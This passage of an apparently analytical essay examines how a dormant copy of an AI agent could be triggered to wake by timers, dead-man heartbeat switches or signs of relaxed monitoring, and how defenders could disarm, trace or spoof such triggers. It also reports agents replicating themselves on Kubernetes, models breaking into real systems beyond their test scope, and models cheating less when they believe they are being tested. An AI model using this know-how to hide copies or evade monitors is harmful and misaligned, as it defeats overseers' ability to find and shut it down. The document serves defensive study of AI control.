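Defenders can also run a suspect program in isolation, set the clock forward and see what happens. For a dormant copy, they only need to run the watcher. They can replace the weights with a harmless placeholder that records any attempt to start it, so no copy wakes during the test.

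Speeding up the clock misses some timers, as Crandall and colleagues showed with the Kama Sutra worm. It deletes files on the third day of each month, but checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects a machine or the machine restarts. If an analyst infects a machine on 1 January and then runs through a year in an hour, the worm will check the date only on 1 January, so the analyst will see no deletions and may conclude that the worm is harmless. To catch a timer like this, the analyst has to restart the machine on many simulated dates.

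Crandall and colleagues proposed a more careful method. They ran worm-infected copies of Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose clock they controlled. They then made time pass about 10 to 35% faster or slower. Values in memory that changed faster or slower with the clock were probably keeping time. The researchers traced how the worm used those values until they found a check, such as whether the day of the month was 20 or later. In principle, an analyst can reverse the result of that check and see what the worm does next without waiting for the date.

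The researchers tried this tracing on six real worms and found conditions on the day of the month in four. The tool couldn't recover conditions on the month or year, and it found nothing useful in the other two worms, Kama Sutra and Sober.X. The researchers had to fill these gaps by hand.

The test environment also affected the results. The Code Red worm spread until the 20th of the month, then attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th. In an early test, it seemed to check the date only once. When the researchers made the simulated network reject its connection attempts, as real machines often would, they saw that it checked the date after every attempt.

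Later tools have automated some of this. Cohen's JavaSith runs browser extensions and other add-ons in a sandbox that skips through waiting periods and can report a false date. Cohen warns that running a program does not reliably reveal date checks and recommends searching the code as well. Evidence for the clock feature is limited. It worked on harmless extensions that set alarms, but the Cyberhaven malware had no date trigger, and the malicious cryptocurrency miner in another case study started immediately.

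A watcher may also get the time from a source other than the local clock. Sober.X contacted time servers from a list of 40 instead of using the infected machine's clock. Crandall and colleagues controlled the date it received by redirecting its requests to their own machine, but they left other outside sources of time to future research. A timer that works this way is harder to test but easier to notice, because its requests show up in network logs.

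If a program does nothing when testers speed up or advance the clock, that is only weak evidence that it has no timer. Some malware can tell that a sandbox is speeding up time by comparing clock readings before and after a pause, according to MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020). A timer may also be only one of several conditions. Even with the clock set two weeks ahead, SUNBURST would have stayed dormant if one of the tools on its list was running.

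### What a long wait does to a timer

A working timer can still fail to wake the copy, because by the set date the copy's server or credentials may be gone, or an update may have changed a driver or library that the model server needs.

Suppose the hardware, the credentials and the software each have an 80% chance of remaining usable through any given year, a figure invented for illustration. If the three are independent, copy B has a 51% chance of being able to start and do its work after one year, and a 13% chance after three. If B, C and D are all waiting on separate machines, the chance that at least one still works is 88% after one year and 35% after three. That chance would be lower if they shared a cloud account or a password, since one change could then disable all of them.

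The NuGet packages largely avoid this problem. Their malicious part is about 20 lines of code inside programs that other people have a reason to keep running, and it needs no special hardware or password. A dormant copy of an AI agent is a large set of files that nobody is maintaining, so it probably could not wait as long as the multi-year timers found in malware.

Shorter waits carry less of this risk. But after two weeks, the network logs may still show B's transfer to its machine, and an investigation that began when someone discovered copy A may still be going on.

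A failed start can also reveal the copy. If the watcher tries to launch a model server that no longer works, it may leave an error in a log. If B does wake and tries a password that an administrator cancelled months earlier, the failed login may be the first sign that B exists.

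## Loss of contact with active copies

A dead-man switch starts copy B when it loses contact with copy A. The name comes from railway controls that stop a train when the driver lets go. In the software version, A sends a signal called a heartbeat at regular intervals, and B's watcher records when the last one arrived. If the time since then exceeds a set limit, called the timeout, the watcher treats A as gone and starts B.

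A working password or an open account can serve as the heartbeat instead of a message, because it shows that nobody has acted against its user yet. The real switches described below all relied on this kind of access.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A heartbeat can fail to arrive because A has stopped, because A is slow, or because something between the two machines has broken. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg studied this problem for groups of computers that must cooperate even if some crash. They assumed a network with no upper limit on how long a message takes, how far clocks drift or how long a computer spends on one step. In such a network, a computer cannot reliably tell whether another has crashed or is only "very slow".

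Suppose the watcher waits three days to hear from A before waking B, but A is running and its messages take four days to arrive. For those three days the watcher receives nothing, just as it would if someone had deleted A. A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because the delay could be longer still. So any rule that is certain to wake B after A stops will also wake B in some cases where A is still running.

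Chandra and Toueg classify failure detectors by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that a detector eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy limits the mistakes it makes about processes that haven't crashed. The strict form of completeness requires every surviving process to eventually suspect each crashed one permanently, while the weaker form requires this of only some surviving process. The strictest form of accuracy requires that no process is suspected before it crashes, and a weaker form requires only that at least one surviving process is never suspected. Either accuracy rule can also be relaxed to hold only from some moment onwards, which makes four forms of accuracy. Combining these with the two forms of completeness gives eight classes of detector.

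Completeness isn't useful by itself, because a detector that suspects every process is complete. So is a watcher that starts B on its first day. For a dormant copy, a failure of completeness means it doesn't wake when it should, and a failure of accuracy means it wakes when it shouldn't.

Engineers usually handle the problem by adjusting the timeout. In Chandra and Toueg's scheme, a computer that doesn't hear from another before the timeout adds it to a list of suspects. If a message from the suspect then arrives, the computer takes the suspect off the list and lengthens the timeout for it. In many real networks these false suspicions eventually stop, but they might never stop if message delays have no limit.

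This works because a computer can withdraw a suspicion. The paper's algorithms also tolerate bad detectors, which can stall the computers' work but can't make them settle on conflicting results. A dead-man switch lacks this protection, because by the time a late heartbeat arrives, B may have loaded its weights and used its credentials, and shutting it down again would not remove the traces. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, that dealt with wrong suspicions by forcing the suspected process to crash. B's watcher can't force A to crash while the two are out of contact, so a false awakening leaves both copies running.

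### A daily heartbeat

Suppose A sends one heartbeat a day, each heartbeat has a 2% chance of going missing by accident, and the watcher wakes its copy after three misses in a row. If the losses are independent, the chance that all three heartbeats go missing in any given three-day run is 0.02³, or 0.000008. A single copy would wait about 350 years on average for a false awakening, while a population of 1,000 copies would have about three false awakenings a year.

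| Misses in a row before waking | Copies, of 1,000, that accidental losses wake within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | About 133 |
| 3 | About 3 |
| 4 | About 0.06, or one every 18 years |

Each extra day of patience cuts the false awakenings sharply and delays a justified awakening by only one day, so patience looks almost free.

That depends on the losses being independent. If all the heartbeats pass through one message service, a single three-day outage of that service wakes all 1,000 copies. One such outage every 350 years would cause as many false awakenings on average as all the separate losses combined. Outages that long are surely more common, since a changed firewall rule or a suspended account could cause one.

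Losing A's own machine would also stop all of its messages at once. At the 20% yearly rate of hardware loss assumed earlier, A is about 70 times more likely to stop for some mundane reason during a year than the watcher is to be misled by three lost messages. The watcher would then be right that A had stopped, but wrong to conclude that somebody had removed it.

### Waking during an investigation

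Whether B could run unnoticed matters more to the copy, and the loss of A is poor evidence of that because the watcher can tell only that A has stopped responding, not why. If defenders removed A, they are probably saving logs and searching for other copies, so B would wake while people were looking for it. If A's server lease lapsed, nobody may be looking, and B could start as safely as on any other day.

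If an investigation cut the chance of safety from the earlier example's 5% to 2%, the waking rule would require the loss L to be less than a forty-ninth of the gain G, instead of a nineteenth. But losing A also favors waking in some ways, because it raises G, since there may be no other copy running, and lowers L if the search is likely to find B anyway. A dead-man switch therefore suits an agent that prioritizes always having some copy running better than one that prioritizes staying hidden.

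### Three real switches

Criminals and a disgruntled employee have built switches of this kind, which all caused damage when triggered but did not restart a stored copy of anything.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 was a worm that spread in November 2025 through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It stole passwords and access tokens (strings that let software log in to a service), posted them in public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and used stolen npm tokens to infect more packages. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages. If the worm had access to neither GitHub nor npm, it tried to destroy the user's files. GitLab (2025) warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories in bulk, or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of machines could destroy data at the same time. In that case, the defenders would have caused the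 kind of shared outage described in the worked example.

GitLab and Datadog Security Labs differ on when the check happened. GitLab describes continuous monitoring. Datadog describes a last resort within the worm's run, after it had tried the machine's own GitHub credentials, then searched GitHub for tokens stolen from other victims, and finally looked for npm credentials. If Datadog is right, the condition could also hold on a machine that had never had a GitHub or npm account. The search for other victims' tokens would normally have saved such a machine, but it would find none once GitHub had removed the repositories. A takedown could then make new infections more destructive, even where the worm had lost no access.

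The Mini Shai-Hulud worm appeared on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack family of web-development tools within six minutes. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), the worm installed a background service that used a stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the service deleted the user's home directory. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the same behaviour and reports that the worm's code became public the next day. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* adds that the service ran for 24 hours. In some cases the worm also published the stolen token with a written threat that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer.

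A variant hidden in the keyv and cacheable packages appeared in August 2026. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) found the same 60-second check, but the attackers supplied the command to run if the token was rejected and could change it remotely. Defenders couldn't know before revoking the token whether doing so would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing. Reinstalling the malware would be the closest any of these switches came to waking a copy. Microsoft calls the command destructive. It also found that the worm tried to install the monitor only on one fallback path, so many infected machines may not have had one.

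The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025) describes an older and simpler switch, written by Davis Lu, a software developer at a company based in Ohio. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities, Lu wrote code that would lock out every user if Lu's account in the company directory were disabled. The code activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put Lu on leave, and affected thousands of users. Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", so anyone who came across it could have guessed what triggered it. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025.

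| Switch | What it checked | What set it off | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Access to GitHub and npm | Access to neither | Tried to destroy the user's files |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | A stolen GitHub token, every 60 seconds | GitHub's rejection of the token | Deleted the user's home directory |
| Lu's code | Lu's account in the company directory | A disabled account | Locked out all users |

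These cases show that a small program can repeatedly check for lost access and respond within a minute. They are weaker evidence that such a program could bring back an AI agent. Deleting files takes one command on a machine where the switch is already running, whereas waking B requires intact weights, suitable hardware and credentials that still work. The attackers behind Mini Shai-Hulud also had a reason to advertise their switch, since knowing about it might make a victim hesitate to revoke the token. But if defenders knew about a switch that woke a hidden copy, they would start looking for the copy.

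### Silence and positive evidence of removal

Mini Shai-Hulud and Lu's code acted on positive evidence, such as a reply from GitHub rejecting the token, rather than on silence. As Marinho points out, a machine with no network connection gets no reply, so disconnecting it doesn't set off this kind of switch. Shai-Hulud 2.0 was closer to a switch that acts on silence. According to GitLab, it fired when it lost access to both services, so an ordinary network failure might also have triggered it.

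A switch that waits for positive evidence avoids the ambiguity that Chandra and Toueg described, but it misses more awakenings. If defenders disconnect the machine and remove the monitor before reconnecting it, the evidence never arrives. Positive evidence can also be misleading, because a token may expire, its owner may replace it routinely, or an administrator may disable the wrong account. GitHub can also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to revocation, such as too many requests from one user.

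### Agents that saw their replicas disappearing

The closest experiment with AI agents involved copies that were already running. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, ran agents as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. A separate process kept reducing the number of instances of the agent's service. The agent could look up that number and give Kubernetes commands, so it monitored its replicas itself and had positive evidence that they were disappearing. The researchers tested 18 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, making 21 configurations, and ran ten trials of each.

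The instructions didn't mention copying, but they came close to asking for it. They said that the agent's primary mission was to keep its service continuously available, that the cluster might scale services down to save resources, and that the agent "must take appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. Adding instances is the normal way to keep a shrinking service available. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as fully successful only if the agent set up a new, separate deployment (a group of instances that Kubernetes manages together) with at least three instances, out of reach of the process shrinking the old one.

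Agents started at least one new instance in 131 of the 210 trials (62%), and 18 of the 21 configurations did so at least once. The agents set up a separate deployment that met the standard in only 25 trials (12%).

| Model | Started a new instance | Set up a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
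| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the same results, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds records of individual runs. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B kept adding instances to the shrinking deployment and never tried anything else. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, detected that the old deployment was still shrinking, and created an unnecessary second replacement. A dead-man switch could make the same mistake. A stays silent after B starts, so a watcher that checks only A will keep trying to start more copies.

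Zhang and colleagues argue that agents copy themselves in riskier ways when their survival is threatened. Claude Sonnet 4 created more instances than it needed in 90% of trials when its replicas were disappearing, but never did so when its task was to handle a surge in requests. However, the tasks differed in more than the threat, since an agent that is only trying to do its job also has a reason to keep adding instances when they keep disappearing.

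Two modified versions of the surge task provided a better test. One forbade the agent to use any cluster resources, and the other also warned that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown and replacement. o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the ban, two with the ban, and three with both the ban and the threat. Zhang and colleagues read the last result as the threat weakening the ban, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban, but Claude Sonnet 4 added instances in all ten trials of each version, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the Claude models as obeying it.

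So the experiment is decent evidence that agents will treat copying themselves as a legitimate way to keep a service running, sometimes even after an instruction that seems to rule it out. It provides little evidence about whether they would do it to survive. The agents also had direct permission to create deployments, which large organisations usually restrict, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less likely to copy themselves.

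### Disarming before disconnecting

Anyone who finds copy A will want to shut it down at once, but this will start dormant copy B if B's watcher monitors A's heartbeat. Victims of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware faced the same problem, because revoking a stolen token, the standard response, would trigger the malware's monitor. Snyk advised them to disable the monitor before revoking the token.

Marinho gives a fuller order for the August variant:

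1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence.
2. Copy the evidence, including the command that the monitor would run and the time it started.
3. Remove the monitor and the other malicious files.
4. Revoke the stolen credentials.

Machines on which the malware definitely ran need rebuilding as well, since a list of known files may be incomplete.

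Responding quickly can do harm if people act separately. In May 2026 the software company Infinum first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes on their own machines. It then scanned every company machine centrally for traces of the malware, without touching any running process. It found no infections, so its plan for dealing with an infected machine remained untested.

Waiting to revoke tokens is also risky, because disconnecting a machine doesn't stop thieves from using a token they have already copied elsewhere. The August campaign grew from roughly ten packages to several hundred within hours, so every hour that an npm token stayed valid gave the worm more time to spread. The order of steps also assumes that losing contact doesn't trigger the switch. If the watcher on a machine is waiting for heartbeats, disconnecting that machine wakes the copy, which is a serious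 problem when defenders don't know which trigger they face.

A dormant copy's watcher would also be harder to find than the worm's, which ran on the infected machine, where a scan could reveal it. B's watcher is probably on B's machine, and A's machine may hold only the program that sends the heartbeats. That program is still worth finding before anyone shuts A down, because its settings should show where the heartbeats go.

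### Keeping the expected signal alive

Defenders can gain time by letting the heartbeats continue. If a small separate program sends them, defenders can stop A's model and cancel its credentials while leaving that program running. If the model writes each message itself, they have to imitate its messages. A longer timeout gives them more room for mistakes. A watcher that waits for three missed days would not react to a one-day interruption, but a monitor that checks every minute might act on a single rejection.

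When the signal is a working token, maintaining the signal requires leaving the token valid. In principle, GitHub could instead answer the monitor's check as if the token still worked and refuse every other request that used it. That would protect the victim's files without leaving the thieves any access.

Defenders would find it hard to know when to stop sending heartbeats. If they have found B and C but don't know that D exists, D will wake after the heartbeats end, however long they have kept them going. They would need to continue until they were confident that no watchers remained, and they may never have good grounds for that confidence.

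### Tracing heartbeats to other copies

Heartbeats, unlike a timer on a local clock, can also lead defenders to the dormant copies. Whether A sends its messages straight to the watchers or the watchers contact A, the traffic at A's machine shows the watchers' addresses. A dead drop, such as a public web page, reveals less because A's traffic leads only to the page, though the company that hosts the page may have records of who reads it.

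Regular contact with active copies helps defenders search for a dormant one. A daily message leaves 90 records of contact with the same address in three months. Backups and software updates leave similar records, so defenders would still have many harmless patterns to rule out. More frequent checks are easier to spot. Each Mini Shai-Hulud monitor contacted GitHub 1,440 times a day with a stolen token, and GitHub could in principle have searched for that pattern and listed the machines behind it.

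Datadog Security Labs measured the spread of Shai-Hulud 2.0 in a similar way. The worm gave every repository it created the same description, so the researchers searched a public archive of GitHub activity for that description. They found more than 14,000 repositories belonging to over 500 users. The true number of victims was probably higher, because the worm sometimes posted one victim's data under another victim's account.

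Tracing works best while A is still sending. Once somebody shuts A down, defenders have only the records they already collected. A watcher that reads from a dead drop may never contact the dead drop again after starting its copy.

### What authentication changes

If A's heartbeats carry no proof of who sent them, defenders who have seen a few can probably forge more and keep B dormant. Forgery is harder if A digitally signs each heartbeat and the watcher checks the signature, because defenders then need A's secret key to make one that the watcher will accept.

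Defenders may be able to get the key, because A must sign its messages automatically and so needs constant access to it. If they take control of the machine while it is running, they may find the key, or they can leave the signing program on. Switching the machine off may erase a key held only in memory, so Marinho's advice to leave an infected machine running is useful here too.

Signed messages are harder for defenders to forge when the signing key isn't on the machine they capture. If Mini Shai-Hulud couldn't reach its main server, it searched GitHub for a message giving a new address and, according to Infinum, trusted the message only if it carried a valid signature. Microsoft found a signed fallback in the August variant too. An infected machine needs only a public key to check these signatures, and that key can't create new ones, so capturing the machine wouldn't let defenders redirect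 the worm to their own server. Heartbeats from a human accomplice could be protected in the same way. Heartbeats from A would lose this protection if defenders captured A's machine intact, because they would also have its signing key.

Signatures don't protect the watcher against blocked messages, so anyone who can block them can wake B. A technician could do this accidentally by unplugging a cable. Defenders without the key may therefore be unable to keep B dormant but still able to wake it when they choose, which is useful only if they are already watching the machine where it will start.

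## Signs that monitoring has been relaxed

A watcher could also wake its copy when people seem to be monitoring AI agents less closely. Of the four triggers, this one comes closest to what the copy needs, because waking is safe for the copy only if nobody would notice in time. It is also the hardest to build. A watcher can check the date or whether a heartbeat has arrived, but an agent usually can't tell whether it is being monitored, so it can't tell when the monitoring stops.

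### Inferring something that can't be seen

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 show how an agent could misjudge whether it is being monitored. The institute had no purpose-built monitoring to follow the tests live, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent that learned this might have concluded that nobody was watching. But the institute's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and the institute declared a security incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

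People can also review an agent's actions later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found by reviewing old transcripts, in which a Claude model broke into real outside systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. An agent's actions can therefore be on record even if nobody reacts to them for months.

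A watcher has to rely on indirect signs, and each of them has other explanations:

| Sign | What else could explain it | What it takes to read the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A company announces a smaller monitoring team | Automated monitors have replaced the staff | A model that can interpret the news |
| An organisation admits a gap in its monitoring | It closed the gap before admitting it | A model that can interpret the news |
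| A security program stops running on B's machine | An update, or monitoring that has moved to the network | A simple check |
| Copy A is still running after a month | Defenders have found A and are studying it | A simple check |

Public admissions of weak monitoring are a poor guide to whether monitoring is still weak, because an organisation has good reason to fix a weakness before describing it in public. When Anthropic published its full account of the four incidents in September 2026, it said it had already put more thorough monitoring in place.

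A simple program can test whether a process is running, an address answers or a phrase appears on a web page, but it can't determine whether "we are reorganising our safety team" means more monitoring or less. A language model could read the whole announcement and compare it with other reports, but running one on B's machine at every check would defeat the purpose of dormancy. If the watcher sent the text to a commercial model service, the service would have records of the account, the payments and the questions. Daily questions about whether AI monitoring has weakened might well make anyone reviewing those records suspicious.

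### Copies that don't report back

Copies that wake and are caught don't report back. This limits the evidence from surviving copies, which otherwise seems better because it shows what happened to agents that actually ran.

If 100 copies wake on the signal from the earlier worked example, which is right 32% of the time, about 32 survive and can report back, and defenders catch the other 68. A watcher that learns only from these reports sees 32 successes and no failures, so the signal looks perfect even though it is wrong about two times in three. Counting the missing reports helps only if the watcher knows why they are missing, because copies can also fail without being caught. Under the earlier figures for decaying hardware, credentials and software, 49 of 100 copies would be unable to start and work after a year even with no monitoring.

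A copy that survives may not be safe either. Suppose a running copy lasts a month in 90% of safe cases and 10% of unsafe ones, where defenders find and remove the rest. Survival then raises the chance of safety from 5% to 32%, as before. If defenders leave running half of the copies they find, to trace others, a copy survives in 55% of unsafe cases, and its survival raises the chance of safety only to 8%. Defenders could also take over a captured copy and have it send reassuring reports.

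Defenders have the same problem in reverse, since they know only about the copies they have caught. But they can test their monitoring with their own agents, while stored copies can test it only by waking one of themselves.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, malware called WannaCry spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit Britain's National Health Service across the country. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, ran a sample that afternoon, saw it contact an unregistered web domain, and immediately registered the domain.

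Registering such domains was routine work for Hutchins. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains that he had registered several thousand in the previous year. Researchers point the domains at a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the traffic malware would otherwise send to its operators. The sinkhole lets researchers locate infected machines and sometimes take control of the malware.

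For the next few hours, Hutchins did not know what registering the domain had done. An analyst at the security group Talos couldn't get the same sample to do anything. An employee who read the code reported that the registration had set off the encryption, which caused some panic, but Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint had concluded the opposite. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. He then changed a setting so that the test machine couldn't reach the domain, and this time the malware encrypted the files. WannaCry tried to connect to the domain, quit if it got an answer and attacked if it didn't, so registering the domain had stopped the spread.

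Hutchins thinks the check was a badly designed test for an analysis environment, or sandbox. Some sandboxes answer requests for any web address, even one that doesn't exist. A program that contacts an unregistered domain and gets an answer can therefore infer that it is in a sandbox, and quit before analysts learn much. Necurs, an older piece of malware, contacted five random domains and quit if all five led to the same server. WannaCry always used the same domain, so once that domain was registered, every copy in the world got the answer that was supposed to indicate a sandbox.

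The other explanation is that the worm's authors wanted an off-switch in case it spread out of control. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, published in Virus Bulletin, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Security researchers routinely register the domains that malware contacts, so the worm's authors should have expected somebody to register this one very quickly. That would let a stranger trigger an off-switch, and it would ruin a sandbox test too. Grooten adds that there are much better ways to build either, and doesn't claim to know the real reason. A simple mistake seems the most likely explanation, which slightly favours Hutchins's account, but nothing published settles the question.

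If Hutchins is right, WannaCry had a crude way of checking whether anyone was studying it. Every copy checked whether the same domain answered, so registering that domain changed the result everywhere. The worm ran if it got no answer, so an administrator who blocked the strange domain, normally a sensible precaution, would have let it run, as Hutchins's own test showed. Hutchins undertook to keep the domain running, because the worm could attack again if the domain stopped answering. The registration also worked only against that version, and the worm's creators could have removed the check and tried again.

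### How well models recognise tests

Language models can look for signs of a test in everything they read. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the study had nine leading models judge whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, measured by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

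Li and colleagues found scores of 0.76 to 0.89 in 2026, but these don't show whether the ability has grown, because they used different transcripts and picked the best questions for each model. The choice of questions alone could move a score by up to 0.08. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. That upper limit is the relevant figure for a dormant copy, because its watcher would ask the question at every check.

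Other measurements count how often models bring up being tested without being asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls this unprompted evaluation awareness. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of one set of test runs, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reports in its system card that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

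A model can also recognise a test and not mention it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested about as often in most safety evaluations as in real use, but warns that this doesn't show the model was unaware. Researchers therefore also look for signs of test recognition inside models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found these internal signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations.

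The newest such figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked an internal sense of being tested to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's system card and complains that the card includes almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

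A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Other Claude models behaved much worse when they were convinced they were in a test.

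### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, its full account of the four break-ins. In each one, a model was doing an exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet.

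Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the session, one item at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions and treated it as part of a simulation in 72%. It did not address the question in the rest.

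So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but the session it was in led it to the wrong conclusion. Its judgement also got worse as the session went on. When researchers interrupted the replayed session soon after the model had decided on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. Hundreds of actions later, it acknowledged this in almost none. A second model, used only for internal research, spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the session, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

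Stronger evidence that its target was real affected Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. At one decision point, adding signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. This matches what Järviniemi and colleagues found when they replayed the British incident.

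Anthropic found no single cause, but it suggests that the models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. It also found weak signs that Mythos 5's stated confidence didn't match its internal state, so calling its behavior a mistake may be too generous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

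If a woken copy made the same error, it might treat a real, closely monitored network as a practice environment. It would then have little reason to hide its activity, which would make it easier for defenders to find, but it could still harm the systems it attacked before they found it. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents.

### Recognising a test and noticing a lapse

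Even a model that recognised tests perfectly would not know whether anyone was monitoring it, because tests can run without live monitoring and real use can be constantly reviewed.

| | Someone is monitoring | Nobody is monitoring at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An evaluation with live monitors that can halt it | The exercises in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred |
| Real use | Agents at work inside Anthropic, where monitors now review nearly all activity afterwards | A forgotten server |

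Test recognition tells a model which row it is in, but the copy needs to know the column.

Tests and lapses in monitoring also leave different clues. A model can often recognize a test from the text it reads, because the wording is tidy or the task is unlikely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that some tasks are suspicious however well researchers disguise them, because people probably don't yet trust AI with such high stakes. Monitoring, however, can use logs and copies of network traffic stored elsewhere, without changing anything the agent reads. Noticing a lapse also requires knowing how closely people were monitoring before, and a dormant copy has only the notes stored with it.

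None of the studies above asked models whether anyone was monitoring them, or whether monitoring had weakened. The scores of 0.76 to 0.95 therefore don't show how well a model could detect that monitoring had weakened.

The sessions in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours and had no live monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight. The models may have been able to notice the lack of monitoring, but their task gave them no reason to check for it.

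### Planting false signs

Defenders can spoof a watcher that depends on signs by feeding it false evidence. They could set up a machine on which logging appears to be off, leave a message saying that nobody is on duty over a holiday, or announce publicly that they have cut back their monitoring. False signs make the real ones less useful to the watcher, and may push its estimate of the chance that waking is safe below the level at which it would wake.

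Defenders can also use decoys to find out which source a copy's watcher reads. If they plant a different sign in each of several places and a copy wakes soon after one of them appears, its watcher probably reads that source. They can then look for other machines that keep contacting that source. They learn much less from a decoy that gets no reaction, because there may be no copy, its watcher may read something else, or it may have recognised the decoy.

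Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale while questioning Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers falsely described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The promise of privacy therefore changed what the model wrote, but not by much.

More capable models will be harder to fool. Fable 5.2 cheated far less once it was told about the benchmark, so a decoy that it recognised would make it look safer than it is. In peralice's checks, it still cheated on an ordinary programming test that happened to have exploitable flaws. Realistic decoys are also hard to make. In Anthropic's simulated environments, a language model writes messages that are supposedly from a person, and Anthropic says that these can reveal the simulation when they read as though a model wrote them.

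Decoys also take up defenders' time and can confuse people on their own side. An apparently unguarded machine may attract human intruders, and staff who believe a false message may stop reporting problems. Hutchins needed help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to keep others from mistaking the WannaCry sinkholes for the criminals' own servers. Some people also have to know about each decoy, and any of them could reveal it.

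An AI company that falsely announced it had relaxed its monitoring would mislead customers, regulators and its own staff as well as any watcher. Once the truth came out, people would have less reason to believe its other statements about safety, including reports of real incidents. Outsiders know about the break-ins described here largely because the organisations involved chose to disclose them. If models learn that signs of a real system are often fake, they may also become more likely to dismiss real ones, as Mythos 5 did.

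This objection applies strongly to false announcements but much less to decoys that only an intruder would find. Registering the WannaCry domain gave the worm a false signal without telling the public anything untrue. A local decoy is also less likely than a public one to wake copies on machines that nobody monitors.

Defenders could instead say that they use decoys, without saying where. The statement would be true, and it would give any watcher that understood it a reason to distrust every sign of relaxed monitoring, but it would not affect a simple watcher that follows a fixed rule.

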